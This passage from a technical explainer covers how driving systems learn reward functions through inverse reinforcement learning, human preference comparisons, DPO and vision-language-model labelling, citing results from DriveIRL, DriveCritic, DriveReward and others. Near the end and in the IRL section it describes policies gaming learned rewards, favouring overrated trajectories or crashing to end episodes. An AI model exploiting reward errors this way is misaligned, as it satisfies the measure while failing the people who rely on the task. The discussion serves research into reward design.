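The model's average closeness is 0.71, compared with 0 for the human, and its average delay is 0.66 seconds, compared with 2 for the human. With a step size of 0.5, these differences of 0.71 and −1.34 raise the weight on closeness to 1.35 and lower the weight on delay to 0.33. The human's choice is now the most probable. Waiting has also become more probable, because the penalty for delay is smaller. At the next update, the model's average delay is 2.02 seconds, almost the same as the human's, so the delay weight barely changes while the closeness weight keeps rising.

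If the updates used only this one scene, both weights would eventually grow without limit, because larger weights can always make the human's choice a little more probable. Recordings in which drivers choose differently prevent this, as does a penalty on large weights, called *regularisation*.

### Generating the alternatives

The sum in the formula covers every trajectory the car could drive, which is too many to compute. Researchers instead sum over a sample of trajectories, and the sample they use affects what the weights mean.

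*Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes a trajectory sampler that finds collision-free paths, smooths them so that a real car could follow them, and adds a range of speed profiles to each. Where two cars meet at a junction, it generates speed profiles for yielding and for going first. It then resamples so that each region of feature space holds roughly the same number of trajectories. Without resampling, a sample with nine ways of yielding and one of going first would make yielding look nine times as likely, even if all ten had the same reward.

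They tested it on recordings from American roundabouts, using 80 training trajectories for cars driving freely and 150 pairs for cars merging. The learned reward predicted free driving with an average error of 0.21 metres, compared with 0.23 for an older IRL method that approximates the sum from the shape of the reward near the human's trajectory, and 0.29 for one that uses only the single best trajectory. In merging traffic the new method's error was 0.07 metres, half that of either older method. Training took about five minutes, compared with at least an hour for the first older method and 21 hours for the second. The study compared the new method only with other IRL methods, so it doesn't show whether learned weights work better than hand-tuned ones.

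The human's exact trajectory is also rarely among the candidates, so developers usually treat the nearest candidate as the human's choice. This can work better than using the recorded trajectory itself. In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) found that their planner's comfort score fell from 0.84 to 0.55 when they used the recorded trajectory. They attribute the poorer result to the recorded trajectory having different characteristics from the generated ones and never being available to the planner on the road.

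### Learned weights against hand-tuned ones

Rosbach, James and colleagues at Volkswagen compared learned weights with an expert's in *Driving with Style* (2019). Their planner generates about 4,000 trajectories in each planning cycle and scores them on 12 features, including acceleration, jerk, and distance from the lane centre and the kerb. They recorded a human driving a prototype car, learned the weights from some stretches of road, and then measured on other stretches how far the planner's best trajectory was from the human's.

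Training from the expert's weights reduced the average distance by 22 per cent on straight roads and 4 per cent on curvy ones. Training from random weights reduced it by 73 and 43 per cent, measured against those random weights. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that IRL can outperform expert tuning without starting from an expert's weights.

The comparison favours IRL in two ways. IRL learned separate weights for straight and curvy roads, while the expert had tuned one set for general driving. The comparison also measured success by closeness to the human, which is what IRL was trained for. The test had no other traffic because the team had switched off object recognition. The team also returned the car to the human's position after every cycle, so errors could not compound.

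Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, also accounted for how other drivers react to the car. A neural network predicts their movements separately for each of the 10 to 30 candidate plans. If the car plans to yield at a junction, for example, the network may predict that the other car goes first. A linear cost then scores each plan together with the predicted reactions, using seven features: speed, three aspects of comfort, the gap ahead, the gap to the side and predicted collisions.

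The planner ranked the candidate trajectory nearest to the human's among its top three in 69.9 per cent of 2,246 urban scenes from Waymo's recordings. The figure was 68.6 per cent for a neural network that scored the same candidates without a linear cost. After five seconds, the best of the planner's top three was 2.8 metres from the human's position, while a rule-based planner's single trajectory was 7.6 metres away, partly because the first planner had three attempts.

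The more useful comparison changes only the weights. Learned weights matched human choices clearly better than weights an expert set by hand. An older IRL method, maximum margin, did almost as well as maximum entropy, which suggests that the benefit comes from fitting the weights to data rather than from the choice of fitting method. Huang and colleagues tested only in open loop and left out safety-critical scenarios, so their results show that the plans are more human-like but not that they are safer.

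### Learned scoring on public roads

Phan-Minh and colleagues, at the self-driving company Motional, used a learned reward to drive a car on the road. Their planner, DriveIRL, generates 50 to 150 trajectories that follow the lane with different amounts of braking and acceleration. A safety filter rejects any trajectory for which the gap ahead would ever fall below 1.5 metres if the car followed it for one second and then braked firmly while all other vehicles braked hard. A small neural network, trained by maximum-entropy IRL on about 556 hours of Las Vegas driving, scores the rest.

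The baseline was the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for keeping a safe distance from the car in front. The results below are from 3,000 simulated scenarios.

| Planner | Collision rate | Tailgating rate | Distance from human trajectory | Comfort score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.5% | 1.9% | 4.48 | 0.90 |
| DriveIRL without safety filter | 0.3% | 1.7% | 2.35 | 0.83 |
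| DriveIRL with safety filter | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.20 | 0.82 |

The learned scorer's clearest gain over the formula is in resembling the human driver. The two differ in collisions by about six scenarios in 3,000, and the filter accounts for much of the total improvement in safety. The formula scored better on comfort, although the simulation moves the car directly along its planned path, which exaggerates jerk.

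Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles on the Las Vegas Strip. The safety driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour, and otherwise only where the test rules required it, such as at construction zones. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and all the takeovers were mandatory. The demonstration in heavy traffic was impressive but far too short to estimate a crash rate, and the team did not drive the same route with another planner for comparison.

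Motional's next planner uses the learned reward for a narrower task. In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that most of DriveIRL's candidate trajectories braked or accelerated too much for the situation, and that sometimes none was suitable. They replaced the generator with Monte Carlo tree search, a look-ahead method. The search selects a rough plan, such as slowing down, and the learned scorer selects the most human-like way to carry it out.

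The search uses its own hand-written reward. Before scaling, the penalty for one half-second step is about 1,000 for hitting a stationary vehicle at 10 metres per second and 1 for standing still on an empty road with a limit of 10 metres per second. Tomov and colleagues drove more than 500 miles in the Las Vegas area with TreeIRL and report that it had the best overall balance of safety, progress, comfort and human-likeness among the planners they compared. Their tests, like DriveIRL's, covered lane following and speed control but not lane changes.

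Other recent work uses IRL to predict what people will do. *SocialTraj* (2025) infers an angle for each surrounding vehicle that represents how its driver weighs their own interests against other people's, then uses that angle to forecast the vehicle's path. General research on IRL still uses the 2008 formula, including *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) lists heavy computation, local optima and a need for large amounts of data among the difficulties of using IRL for driving.

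These driving systems all use the learned reward to rank or predict trajectories, and none trains a driving policy on it by reinforcement learning. That would be a harder test of the reward, because training would push the policy toward any behaviour the reward overvalues.

### Many rewards fit the same driving

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, calls inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) "inherently ill-posed" because different rewards can lead to the same best policy. In the extreme case, a reward that is the same for every trajectory makes every way of driving optimal, including the human's.

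Maximum-entropy IRL does rule out that explanation in the van example. A constant reward would give each candidate a probability of one third, while the updated weights give the human's choice one half. But adding the same amount to the cost of every candidate in a scene changes none of the probabilities, so the recordings can't determine that amount. The amount doesn't affect a planner that only ranks candidates, but it can matter a great deal in reinforcement learning, because drives differ in length. Adding a point of reward per second encourages a policy to prolong the drive, and subtracting one encourages it to end the drive early, even by crashing if a crash ends the episode. Bayesian IRL keeps a probability distribution over the rewards that fit, instead of choosing one.

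The designer's choices also enter the reward through the features. Both Wu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues measure speed by its difference from the speed limit, so their rewards penalise someone who sensibly drives at half the limit in thick fog. Training on recordings can reduce the weight on speed, but it can't change the assumption that the limit is the ideal speed. Using a neural network reduces the dependence on the designer's choices but doesn't remove it. DriveIRL's network has about 88,700 adjustable parameters, but its inputs are six kinds of feature that engineers chose. When Phan-Minh and colleagues removed time to collision from these inputs, the collision rate rose from 0.1 to 5.5 per cent.

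A weight also depends on which alternative paths the reward has to account for. In merging traffic, Wu and colleagues' method gave longitudinal acceleration a weight of 1 and distance to the other car a weight of 0.007. The sampler had already removed colliding paths, so the reward didn't have to account for why people avoid them. The small distance weight therefore can't mean that drivers hardly mind a collision, although Wu and colleagues read the weights as a sign of what drivers care about. The weights may work well with that sampler and still be dangerous as the reward for a policy that can choose colliding paths.

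### Drivers who err, and drivers who differ

The maximum-entropy model treats an occasional slip as noise, but a habit is harder to separate from a preference. If most drivers follow lorries too closely, a reward fitted to their driving will favour doing the same.

Recorded drivers also sometimes respond to events that the car can't observe when it plans. Tomov and colleagues give the example of a light that turns green after the planning moment. A scorer trained to match the whole trajectory would have to predict that change, so they give much more weight to the first part of each trajectory, where the driver's behaviour depends mainly on what the car can already observe.

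Another problem is that drivers differ. Wu and colleagues assume that all drivers share roughly one reward, so their result is an average. Suppose that half of drivers speed up to stay ahead of a merging car, half brake to let it in, and nobody holds a steady speed, because that would lead to a collision. If the only feature is signed acceleration, the human average is zero. A weight of zero matches that average but makes all three options equally likely, including holding a steady speed. A feature for the gap between the cars would fix this case, but the designer has to think of it. *SocialTraj* infers a separate setting for each driver, which avoids some of the averaging but doesn't settle which driver the car should resemble.

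Developers can choose whose driving the model learns from. Motional used a skilled driver. Huang and colleagues learned their cost function only from the tracks that Waymo's dataset labels as the self-driving car, because those tracks contain no aggressive or unsafe behaviour, so it is unclear how well their weights represent ordinary drivers. Choosing careful drivers also removes most of the near misses from which a model might learn how bad various dangers are.

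### Adversarial IRL and new conditions

Suppose drivers on dry roads stay two seconds behind the car in front. Both a reward for keeping a two-second gap and a reward for being able to stop in time would explain this. On ice, a policy trained to be able to stop would leave a much longer gap than one trained to keep two seconds.

Adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine published in 2018, is an attempt to recover a reward that still works when conditions change. A policy drives in a simulator, and a second network, the *discriminator*, estimates the probability that a given step came from a human and not from the policy. The policy learns to make its steps harder to distinguish from human ones, while the discriminator learns to keep distinguishing them. The policy's own driving therefore supplies the alternatives, with no need for a fixed list of candidates. For a step from state *s* to state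 *s′* by action *a*, the discriminator's estimate is

$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f = g(s) + \gamma\, h(s') - h(s)$$

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy gives to the action. When *D* is one half everywhere, the discriminator can no longer separate the two.

The split inside *f* separates the reward from information specific to the training roads. The function *g* becomes the reward and depends only on the state, so the car can earn reward only for the states it reaches. A reward that also depended on the action might favour gentle braking 50 metres before a junction, because on dry roads this stops the car in time. On ice, it would still favour gentle braking as the car slid through the junction. The two *h* terms, which have the same form as potential-based shaping, capture which states are promising on the training roads. For new conditions, developers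 discard *h* and train a new policy on *g*.

*g* is guaranteed to match the true reward, up to a constant, only if the true reward depends on the state alone and an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome. The second condition doesn't hold in traffic. The method also doesn't determine which of the two rewards in the two-second gap example is correct, because both depend only on the state and fit dry-road recordings about equally well. Someone would have to record driving on ice or choose between the rewards on other grounds.

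Training can also be unstable, and a closely related adversarial method tends to learn only a few of the demonstrated behaviours, according to the 2025 review. Wu and colleagues compared their method with guided cost learning, an earlier technique that also trains a reward network and a policy together. Guided cost learning had an average error of 3.7 metres in free driving and 47 metres on a road layout it had not trained on, compared with 0.2 and 0.7 metres for their linear reward. They note that their training sets were probably too small for neural networks, so the result is weak evidence of how such methods would perform with more data.

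### Recordings with almost no crashes

The most serious gap in the recorded data is the lack of crashes. TreeIRL's 1,360 hours of training data would cover about 54,000 km at an assumed average of 40 km/h. At the American rate of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, we would expect 0.07 crashes in that distance. Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving*, discuss the same shortage in pedestrian-detection data. They consider it infeasible to find a dataset in which the recording car is about to hit someone, and recommend adding simulated scenes.

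IRL can learn something from crashes that people avoided, as long as some of the candidate trajectories crash. Huang and colleagues' feature for predicted collisions works this way. The model gives colliding candidates some probability, but humans avoid them, so training raises the weight on collisions. However, the recordings provide very little information about how large that weight should be.

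Suppose that in every scene one candidate crashes and is otherwise as good as the human's choice. With a collision penalty of 10, the model makes the crash about 22,000 times less likely than the human's choice. Raising the penalty to 10 million makes the full set of recorded choices at most 1.6 times as probable across 10,564 scenes, the size of Huang and colleagues' training set. The data therefore barely favour one penalty over the other. The learned penalty depends more on regularisation and the length of training, even though it determines how much risk a policy will accept in exchange for progress.

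If none of the candidates crashes, a collision feature is zero for all of them and for the human. Its gradient is then also zero, so the data never changes its weight.

The candidate nearest to the human's trajectory can itself be unsafe, since a small difference in position may be enough to cause a collision. Phan-Minh and colleagues therefore removed possibly unsafe candidates before choosing which one to treat as the human's. When they skipped this step, the collision rate in simulation rose from 0.1 to 3.6 per cent. Much of the learned scorer's safety came from this hand-written rule, just as the protection provided by DriveIRL's filter and TreeIRL's search came from hand-written rules.

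Researchers can get information about crashes without recording any by showing people simulated or planned trajectories and asking which are worse. A person can recognise that a plan would hit a cyclist without anyone driving it.

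## Learning a reward from human judgements, labels and vision-language models

People who compare two planned trajectories only rank them, but training requires a number for each. The standard way to turn rankings into numbers is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952.

### From comparisons to a score

Let *r*(A) be the number that a reward model gives to trajectory A in a particular scene. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people choose trajectory A over trajectory B with probability

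$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

This is the maximum-entropy formula with only two candidates, and with reward in place of cost. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. A gap of 1 makes it 73 per cent and a gap of 3 makes it 95 per cent. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices probable, by minimising

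$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

Suppose a car approaches a cyclist. Plan A brakes late and plan B slows down early. An untrained reward model scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.4, but the rater prefers B. The model gave that choice a probability of σ(−0.6), or 0.35, so the loss is 1.04. The gradient raises B's score and lowers A's in proportion to 1 − 0.35. With a step size of 0.5, B rises to 0.72 and A falls to 0.68. The probability of the rater's choice rises to 0.51, and the loss falls to 0.67. In a real network, the update changes weights that all trajectories share, so other plans that brake late near cyclists also score lower. A few thousand comparisons can therefore train the model to score trajectories that nobody compared.

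As in maximum-entropy IRL, only differences in reward between plans in the same scene matter, so the comparisons can't show whether the best plan is good or only the least bad. This isn't a problem for GRPO, which uses only those differences.

A more serious limit is that the gap between two scores reflects how consistently people agree rather than how much the difference matters. If 99 in 100 raters prefer a slightly smoother stop, the gap settles at ln 99, or about 4.6, the same as if 99 in 100 prefer a near miss to a collision. Simple comparisons therefore can't provide the crash penalty that was also missing from recorded driving.

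The formula works the same way whoever makes the comparisons, so the source of the labels determines what the reward can capture. When people supply them, the reward can reflect things nobody has written down, such as whether passengers would find a gap frightening. Many learned driving rewards instead get their labels from a written score, usually PDMS or EPDMS. Computing such a score from its formula requires a detailed map and the position and later movement of every nearby road user, which a simulator or human annotators have to provide. A network that predicts the score from camera images needs none of this after training, so developers can use it on ordinary footage. However, the network inherits the score's omissions. For example, a perfect copy of PDMS would give the plan that drives smoothly past its exit the same 0.917 that PDMS does.

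### Marks and choices from human raters

Waymo has published human ratings of planned trajectories in unusual situations. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 clips of events such as a scooter falling in front of the car. Such events are rare, and automatic filters and human reviewers kept about 0.03 per cent of a sample of 6.4 million miles. At certain moments in a clip, expert raters score three possible five-second trajectories from 0 to 10. A planner's Rater Feedback Score depends on how closely its trajectory matches the rated ones.

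These marks cover cases that PDMS handles badly. Computing PDMS requires annotations of where each obstacle is and where it goes, which are hard to make for a flock of birds. PDMS also gives zero to any plan that leaves the drivable area, while a rater can give a high mark to a plan that puts two wheels on the verge to avoid a collision.

The marks have practical limits as a source of training rewards. Waymo released them only for the 479 validation clips. Song, Li and colleagues (2025) add in *DriveCritic* that human marking is expensive and that, without a public marking guide, nobody outside Waymo can tell what separates a 7 from an 8. Scoring a plan by the nearest rated trajectory can also be inaccurate, because a small sideways difference may decide whether the car hits something.

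Song and colleagues collected comparisons instead of ratings. They first used EPDMS to score the human drivers in NAVSIM's test scenes. The drivers averaged 0.90 and lost many of their points on progress and lane keeping. A driver who stays more than half a metre from the lane centre for over two seconds gets zero for lane keeping, even if they moved over to pass a stopped vehicle. The team then built 5,730 pairs, each containing a human's trajectory and an alternative with a clearly different progress score. In more than half of the pairs, one trajectory also failed on lane keeping. One of the researchers labelled all 1,166 test pairs and discarded any that were too close to call.

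DriveCritic's vision-language model has 7 billion parameters. It takes three camera views, a map of the scene with the trajectories drawn on it, the car's speed, acceleration and route command, and the two disputed sub-scores. It writes out its reasoning and then chooses trajectory A or B. Its choice matched the human label on 76.0 per cent of the test pairs, compared with 41.4 per cent for EPDMS, 55.2 per cent for GPT-5 without extra training, and 64.8 per cent for an ordinary image classifier trained on the same data.

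EPDMS did worse than guessing, but Song and colleagues had searched for scenes that it was likely to get wrong, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary scenes. The result for DriveCritic is harder to interpret. The annotator preferred the human driver's trajectory in 912 of the 1,166 pairs (78.2 per cent), so a model that could recognise the human's trajectory and always chose it would beat DriveCritic without weighing the merits of either trajectory. The training data make this shortcut more likely, because the team automatically marked the human's trajectory as preferred in pairs that involve lane keeping. GPT-5 labelled the other pairs using the annotator's guidelines, and it agreed with the annotator on 82 per cent of such pairs in the test set.

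Swapping the order of the two trajectories changed DriveCritic's answer in 18 per cent of pairs. DriveCritic has no information about movement over time, which can cause errors when a traffic light changes. Song and colleagues leave training a planner with it to future work.

The labels are uncertain because they come from one person. *DriveJudge* (2026), which presents a language model that can call on rule-based checks when needed, uses 862 of the same project's pairs. Song and colleagues had already discarded the pairs they found ambiguous, but the *DriveJudge* team removed more that seemed to have no clear answer. The two papers also differ on who did the labelling. According to *DriveJudge*, GPT-4 labelled the pairs and humans verified its answers.

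DriveCritic is still an attempt to capture human judgement, even if some of its training labels only approximate it. The position is less clear for planners that developers describe as trained on human feedback. Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collect human driving in a chosen style, such as aggressive overtaking, and fine-tune a planner to match it. For a planned trajectory *x* and the human's trajectory *x*\*, the reward is

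$$R = -w_{\text{avg}}\, d_{\text{avg}}(x, x^*) - w_{\text{final}}\, d_{\text{final}}(x, x^*)$$

where the two distances cover the whole path and its end point. This system, TrajHF, therefore has no reward model that predicts people's preferences. Human judgement enters when someone decides which recordings show the style, and the reward then measures closeness to those recordings, with the weaknesses of imitation. TrajHF's PDMS of 93.95 is high, but Li and colleagues credit it to the design of the planner, so it isn't evidence for human feedback.

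*Gen-Drive* (2024) trains a separate reward model on preference pairs, then uses reinforcement learning to make its planner favour the candidates that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation* (2023) trained a reward model on people's preferences about realism and used it to improve the simulated traffic around a car. Yang and colleagues also list rewards based on physiological signals and EEG recordings of brain activity. These might register a passenger's fright, which hand-written rewards leave out.

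### Training on preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) updates the policy from preference pairs without first training a reward model. It relies on a standard result about policies that seek reward but pay a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the imitation policy. The best such policy is

$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r(a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} + \text{constant}$$

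where *a* is a trajectory and a smaller β permits a larger departure. The constant is the same for every trajectory in the scene, so it cancels when this expression replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss. The loss for a preferred trajectory *a*_w and a rejected one *a*_l becomes

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi(a_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_w)} - \log \frac{\pi(a_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_l)}\right]\right)$$

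Before training, the policy equals the reference, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred trajectory and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket rises to 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss falls only to 0.63, so training keeps pushing the two probabilities further apart.

Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, apply this method to a policy that chooses among 8,192 fixed trajectories obtained by clustering human driving. They first train the policy on a target that combines each trajectory's PDMS with its closeness to the human's path. For the DPO stage, they sample 1,024 trajectories in each scene and prefer the one with the best combined score. They reject the one closest to the human's path among those with a PDMS below 0.3. In an overtaking scene, the rejected trajectory might follow the human's path almost exactly but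 clip the other car. Two extra penalties stop the policy from drifting too far.

The DPO stage raised the PDMS from 88.8 to 90.0. Rejecting the trajectory with the lowest combined score instead raised it only to 89.3, so more than half of the gain came from choosing an informative comparison. In the first stage, training on PDMS without the human path led to more progress but more collisions, and the PDMS itself was lower, at 87.2.

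DriveDPO uses a hand-written score, PDMS, and a distance formula to choose the preferred trajectories, with no human comparisons. The system therefore imitates a score rather than learning human judgement. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that PDMS cannot capture every risk in complex driving. In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, their policy had a driving score of 62.0, compared with 42.4 for the imitation planner VAD, but it scored lower on comfort, at 26.8 compared with 46.0.

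Other projects use the same loss but get their preferences from different sources. Yang and colleagues describe VL-DPO, in which a vision-language model picks the better trajectory, and TakeAD, which builds its preference pairs from moments when an expert took over from the policy. A takeover is direct evidence that the expert judged the policy's driving unacceptable, but it doesn't measure how much worse that driving was than the expert's.

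### DriveReward: seven scores from a camera image

Chen and colleagues built DriveReward to score a trajectory using a front camera image, the car's speed and acceleration, and its route command. Ordinary recordings contain few bad trajectories to learn from, so they added *counterfactual* ones, which nobody drove in the recorded scene. For each NAVSIM training scene, they combined the human driver's trajectory with others from a library of trajectories driven from a similar starting state and with the output of existing planners. Many of the added trajectories would hit another car, leave the road or deviate from the route in that scene. About 30 per cent of the trajectories in the finished dataset fail to follow the route command.

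NAVSIM's rules then compute the five parts of PDMS for each trajectory, and another rule checks the command. Qwen3.5, a large vision-language model, does the remaining labelling. It receives the camera image with the trajectory drawn in green and coloured marks where the rules found a collision or a departure from the road. It gives a legality score of 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 otherwise, and writes an explanation of the other scores.

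The reward model is much smaller, with about 1 billion parameters, and receives the image without the marks. It learns to write an explanation followed by the seven scores. The table gives its accuracy on 5,000 test samples.

| Score | Source of the label | Result on test samples |
|---|---|---|
| No collision ("safety") | NAVSIM's rules | 80.6% correct |
| Drivable area | NAVSIM's rules | 81.2% correct |
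| Progress | NAVSIM's rules | average error 0.23 |
| Time to collision | NAVSIM's rules | not tested |
| Comfort | NAVSIM's rules | not tested |
| Command following | Sideways distance from the human's end point | 99.9% correct |
| Legality | Qwen3.5 | 97.6% correct |

A general model with 8 billion parameters but without this training scored only 64.2 per cent on safety and 63.7 per cent on drivable area, so size alone did not make up for the missing training. The written explanations also helped a great deal. Without them, DriveReward's accuracy on safety fell to 71.3 per cent and its average progress error rose to 0.42.

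Even so, the model is wrong about collisions in almost one trajectory in five. Mistakes on the first two scores matter most, because these scores multiply the rest of PDMS and an error in either can change a good mark to zero. If the two kinds of error were independent, the model would get both scores right for only 65 per cent of trajectories. The average progress error changes PDMS by about 0.1, which is more than a trajectory would gain by covering 100 per cent of the possible distance instead of 80 per cent.

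This noisy reward still improved driving policies. Chen and colleagues compared three rewards: the model's predicted PDMS, the rule-based PDMS, and a mixture of the rule-based PDMS with the predicted command and legality scores.

| Policy and measure | Before RL | Predicted PDMS | Rule-based PDMS | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B, PDMS | 80.8 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| InternVL3-8B, PDMS | 85.6 | 86.8 | 87.9 | 88.4 |
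| DiffusionDriveV2, PDMS | 89.1 | 90.7 | – | – |
| InternVL3-8B, Bench2Drive driving score | 40.2 | 51.4 | 55.0 | 57.1 |
| InternVL3-8B, Bench2Drive success rate | 14.5% | 20.8% | 25.0% | 27.2% |
| InternVL3-8B, Bench2Drive comfort | 42.9 | 19.2 | 14.8 | 11.4 |

On NAVSIM, the predicted reward produced about half of the improvement that the rules produced, which is useful for footage where the rules can't run. But PDMS was both the training target and the measure of success, so the gain mainly shows that the predicted reward was accurate enough to raise the actual score. Bench2Drive is a better test of the driving. There, the predicted reward produced three quarters of the rules' gain in driving score, even though the reward model had learned from real camera images and had to score simulated scenes.

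The mixed reward divides its weights differently:

$$\text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C} + 2\,\text{CF} + 2\,\text{LG}}{16}$$

where CF is command following and LG is legality. For a plan with a progress score of 0.8 and full marks otherwise, driving past the exit now lowers the reward from 0.94 to 0.81. That partly repairs an omission in PDMS. Running a red light costs the same 0.125, whereas EPDMS treats traffic-light compliance as a multiplier. The new terms also reduce comfort's share of the weight from a sixth to an eighth, which may be why comfort fell furthest under the mixed reward.

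Chen and colleagues also used DriveReward to choose among four plans from a trained planner. Always choosing the plan with the highest true PDMS would have raised the planner's average from 90.3 to 93.0, but DriveReward's choices raised it only to 90.5. The chosen plans travelled farther than the planner's usual output but scored slightly worse on collisions, drivable area and time to collision. Random errors partly cancel over many scenes during training, whereas a single error in selection can make the car follow a worse plan. Four plans from the same planner are also likely to be similar, so DriveReward has to detect small differences between them.

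DriveReward therefore copies written rules for everything except legality, where the reward reflects a language model's interpretation of the scene. None of the seven scores records a person's opinion of the driving.

### Replacing the simulator, and learning from staged crashes

Jiang, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *IRL-VLA*, train a network to imitate the newer score, EPDMS. This "reward world model" takes images from several cameras and a planned trajectory, and predicts eight of the nine sub-scores, leaving out extended comfort because it needs two simulations per scene. To collect varied examples, they save the rough trajectories their planner produces on the way to a final plan, add typical human trajectories, and start the car from several positions in each scene. NAVSIM's simulator scores all the trajectories, and the network learns to match those scores. Jiang and colleagues then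 use its predictions as the reward in PPO, without running the simulator.

Jiang and colleagues, at the engineering company Bosch, call this inverse reinforcement learning, but they train a network on scores that a program has already calculated instead of inferring a reward from what drivers chose. The labels therefore contain no human judgement beyond the designers' choice of rules. The learned reward may also differ from EPDMS itself. EPDMS multiplies by the collision and drivable-area terms, whereas Jiang and colleagues write their reward as a weighted sum of all eight terms. If they implemented it as written, a collision would lower the reward without setting it to zero.

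The reinforcement learning stage improved the policy only slightly, raising its EPDMS on a difficult set of NAVSIM scenes from 74.4 after imitation to 74.9. The approach is attractive mainly because a network can score a trajectory much faster than a simulator that has to render sensor images.

A simulator can also provide the crashes that recordings lack. In *RELACS*, Çakar, Hamdan and colleagues use CARLA to create different versions of the same drive. In one the expert drives normally, in others the car receives the wrong route command, and in another it doesn't brake. A network takes a short video of the drive as input and predicts the penalty for infractions, the distance covered, how promising the situation is, and specific events such as hitting a vehicle.

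The team compared it with two earlier rewards based on video prediction, Vista and VIPER. Such rewards tend to treat driving as good when the video unfolds as a model expects, so an unusual but safe scene can lose points. On YouTube videos, the average scores were:

| Reward | Expert driving | Near crash | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| RELACS | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Vista | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| VIPER | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

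RELACS separates crashes from good driving, which the other two barely do, even though all the crashes in its training data were simulated. It belongs with the models that imitate written scores, because its targets are quantities that a simulator computes. Its scores also depend on the style of the images. When Çakar and colleagues tested it, its average estimate of how promising the situation was dropped from 0.79 on real driving video to 0.61 on a rendered version. They present no policy trained with this reward. A planner that used it to compare options would also need a video of each one, which requires a simulator or a model that generates realistic footage.

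### Rewards from a written description

Another approach needs no labelled driving at all. CLIP is a network trained on images and their captions. It turns an image or a sentence into a list of numbers, and gives similar lists to an image and a sentence that describes it. For an image *o* and a sentence *l*, the reward is the similarity of the two lists:

$$r = \text{sim}\big(f_I(o), f_L(l)\big)$$

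A developer can reward the policy whenever the scene resembles a written description, but "the car is driving safely" is too vague in practice, because many different scenes can show safe driving. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the scene with two descriptions, one of a desired outcome and one of an undesired outcome.

A single image still doesn't show what is about to happen. A pedestrian waiting on the pavement can look almost the same as one stepping into the road. DriveVLM-RL adds a large vision-language model that examines several frames and describes the risk in words. Running this model at every step would make training too slow, so it runs only when a small object detector finds something safety-critical, such as a pedestrian. The final reward combines both signals with information about the car's state.

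Huang, Sheng and colleagues use vision-language models only during training, so the car doesn't have to wait for them on the road. One answer can take half a second to two seconds, while vehicle control needs a decision every 20 to 100 milliseconds. In CARLA, they report the highest success rate among the methods they compared and an average collision severity of 1.75 km/h, compared with 10.09 km/h for the strongest baseline that used a vision-language model. Collision rates stayed low even when they removed the explicit penalty for crashing.

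For this reward, the developers describe what they want in a sentence, and a network trained for other purposes scores how well each scene matches it. The reward does not copy a driving score or use anyone's judgement of particular trajectories. The developers avoid choosing many numerical thresholds, but they then depend on what the network associates with their words.

### Errors from the labelling model

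When a language model labels the training data, the effect of its mistakes depends on whether they are random. Suppose people unanimously prefer plan B, but the labelling model picks A 18 per cent of the time, which was GPT-5's error rate on DriveCritic's progress pairs. If the mistakes are random, the Bradley-Terry reward gap between the plans settles at ln(0.82/0.18), about 1.5, instead of continuing to grow. The reward model still ranks B first, and with enough data it can become more accurate than its labeller. But if the labelling model always misses faded solid lines, the reward model learns to score crossing them as legal, and more labels from the same model won't correct this.

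Testing against the same labels can't reveal such a mistake. DriveReward's 97.6 per cent for legality measures agreement with Qwen3.5, and Chen and colleagues report no human check of Qwen3.5's answers. Violations are also rare in their data, so a model that called every trajectory legal would score highly.

Missing information causes a related problem. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 systems that score videos of robots at work. None flagged when the camera view needed to judge the video was missing. The tests did not involve cars, but DriveReward can also lack a view it needs, because its only camera faces forwards. If a plan changes lanes into a car alongside, DriveReward still returns a collision score without an image of that car.

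## How a policy games a learned reward

DriveReward misjudges collisions in almost one trajectory in five, yet training on its scores still raised the true PDMS. A reward model can be wrong often and still be useful if the policy doesn't learn to produce the trajectories that the model overrates. But training pushes the policy towards those trajectories, because the update reinforces any trajectory that scores highly, even if the score is wrong.

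### Why selection favours errors

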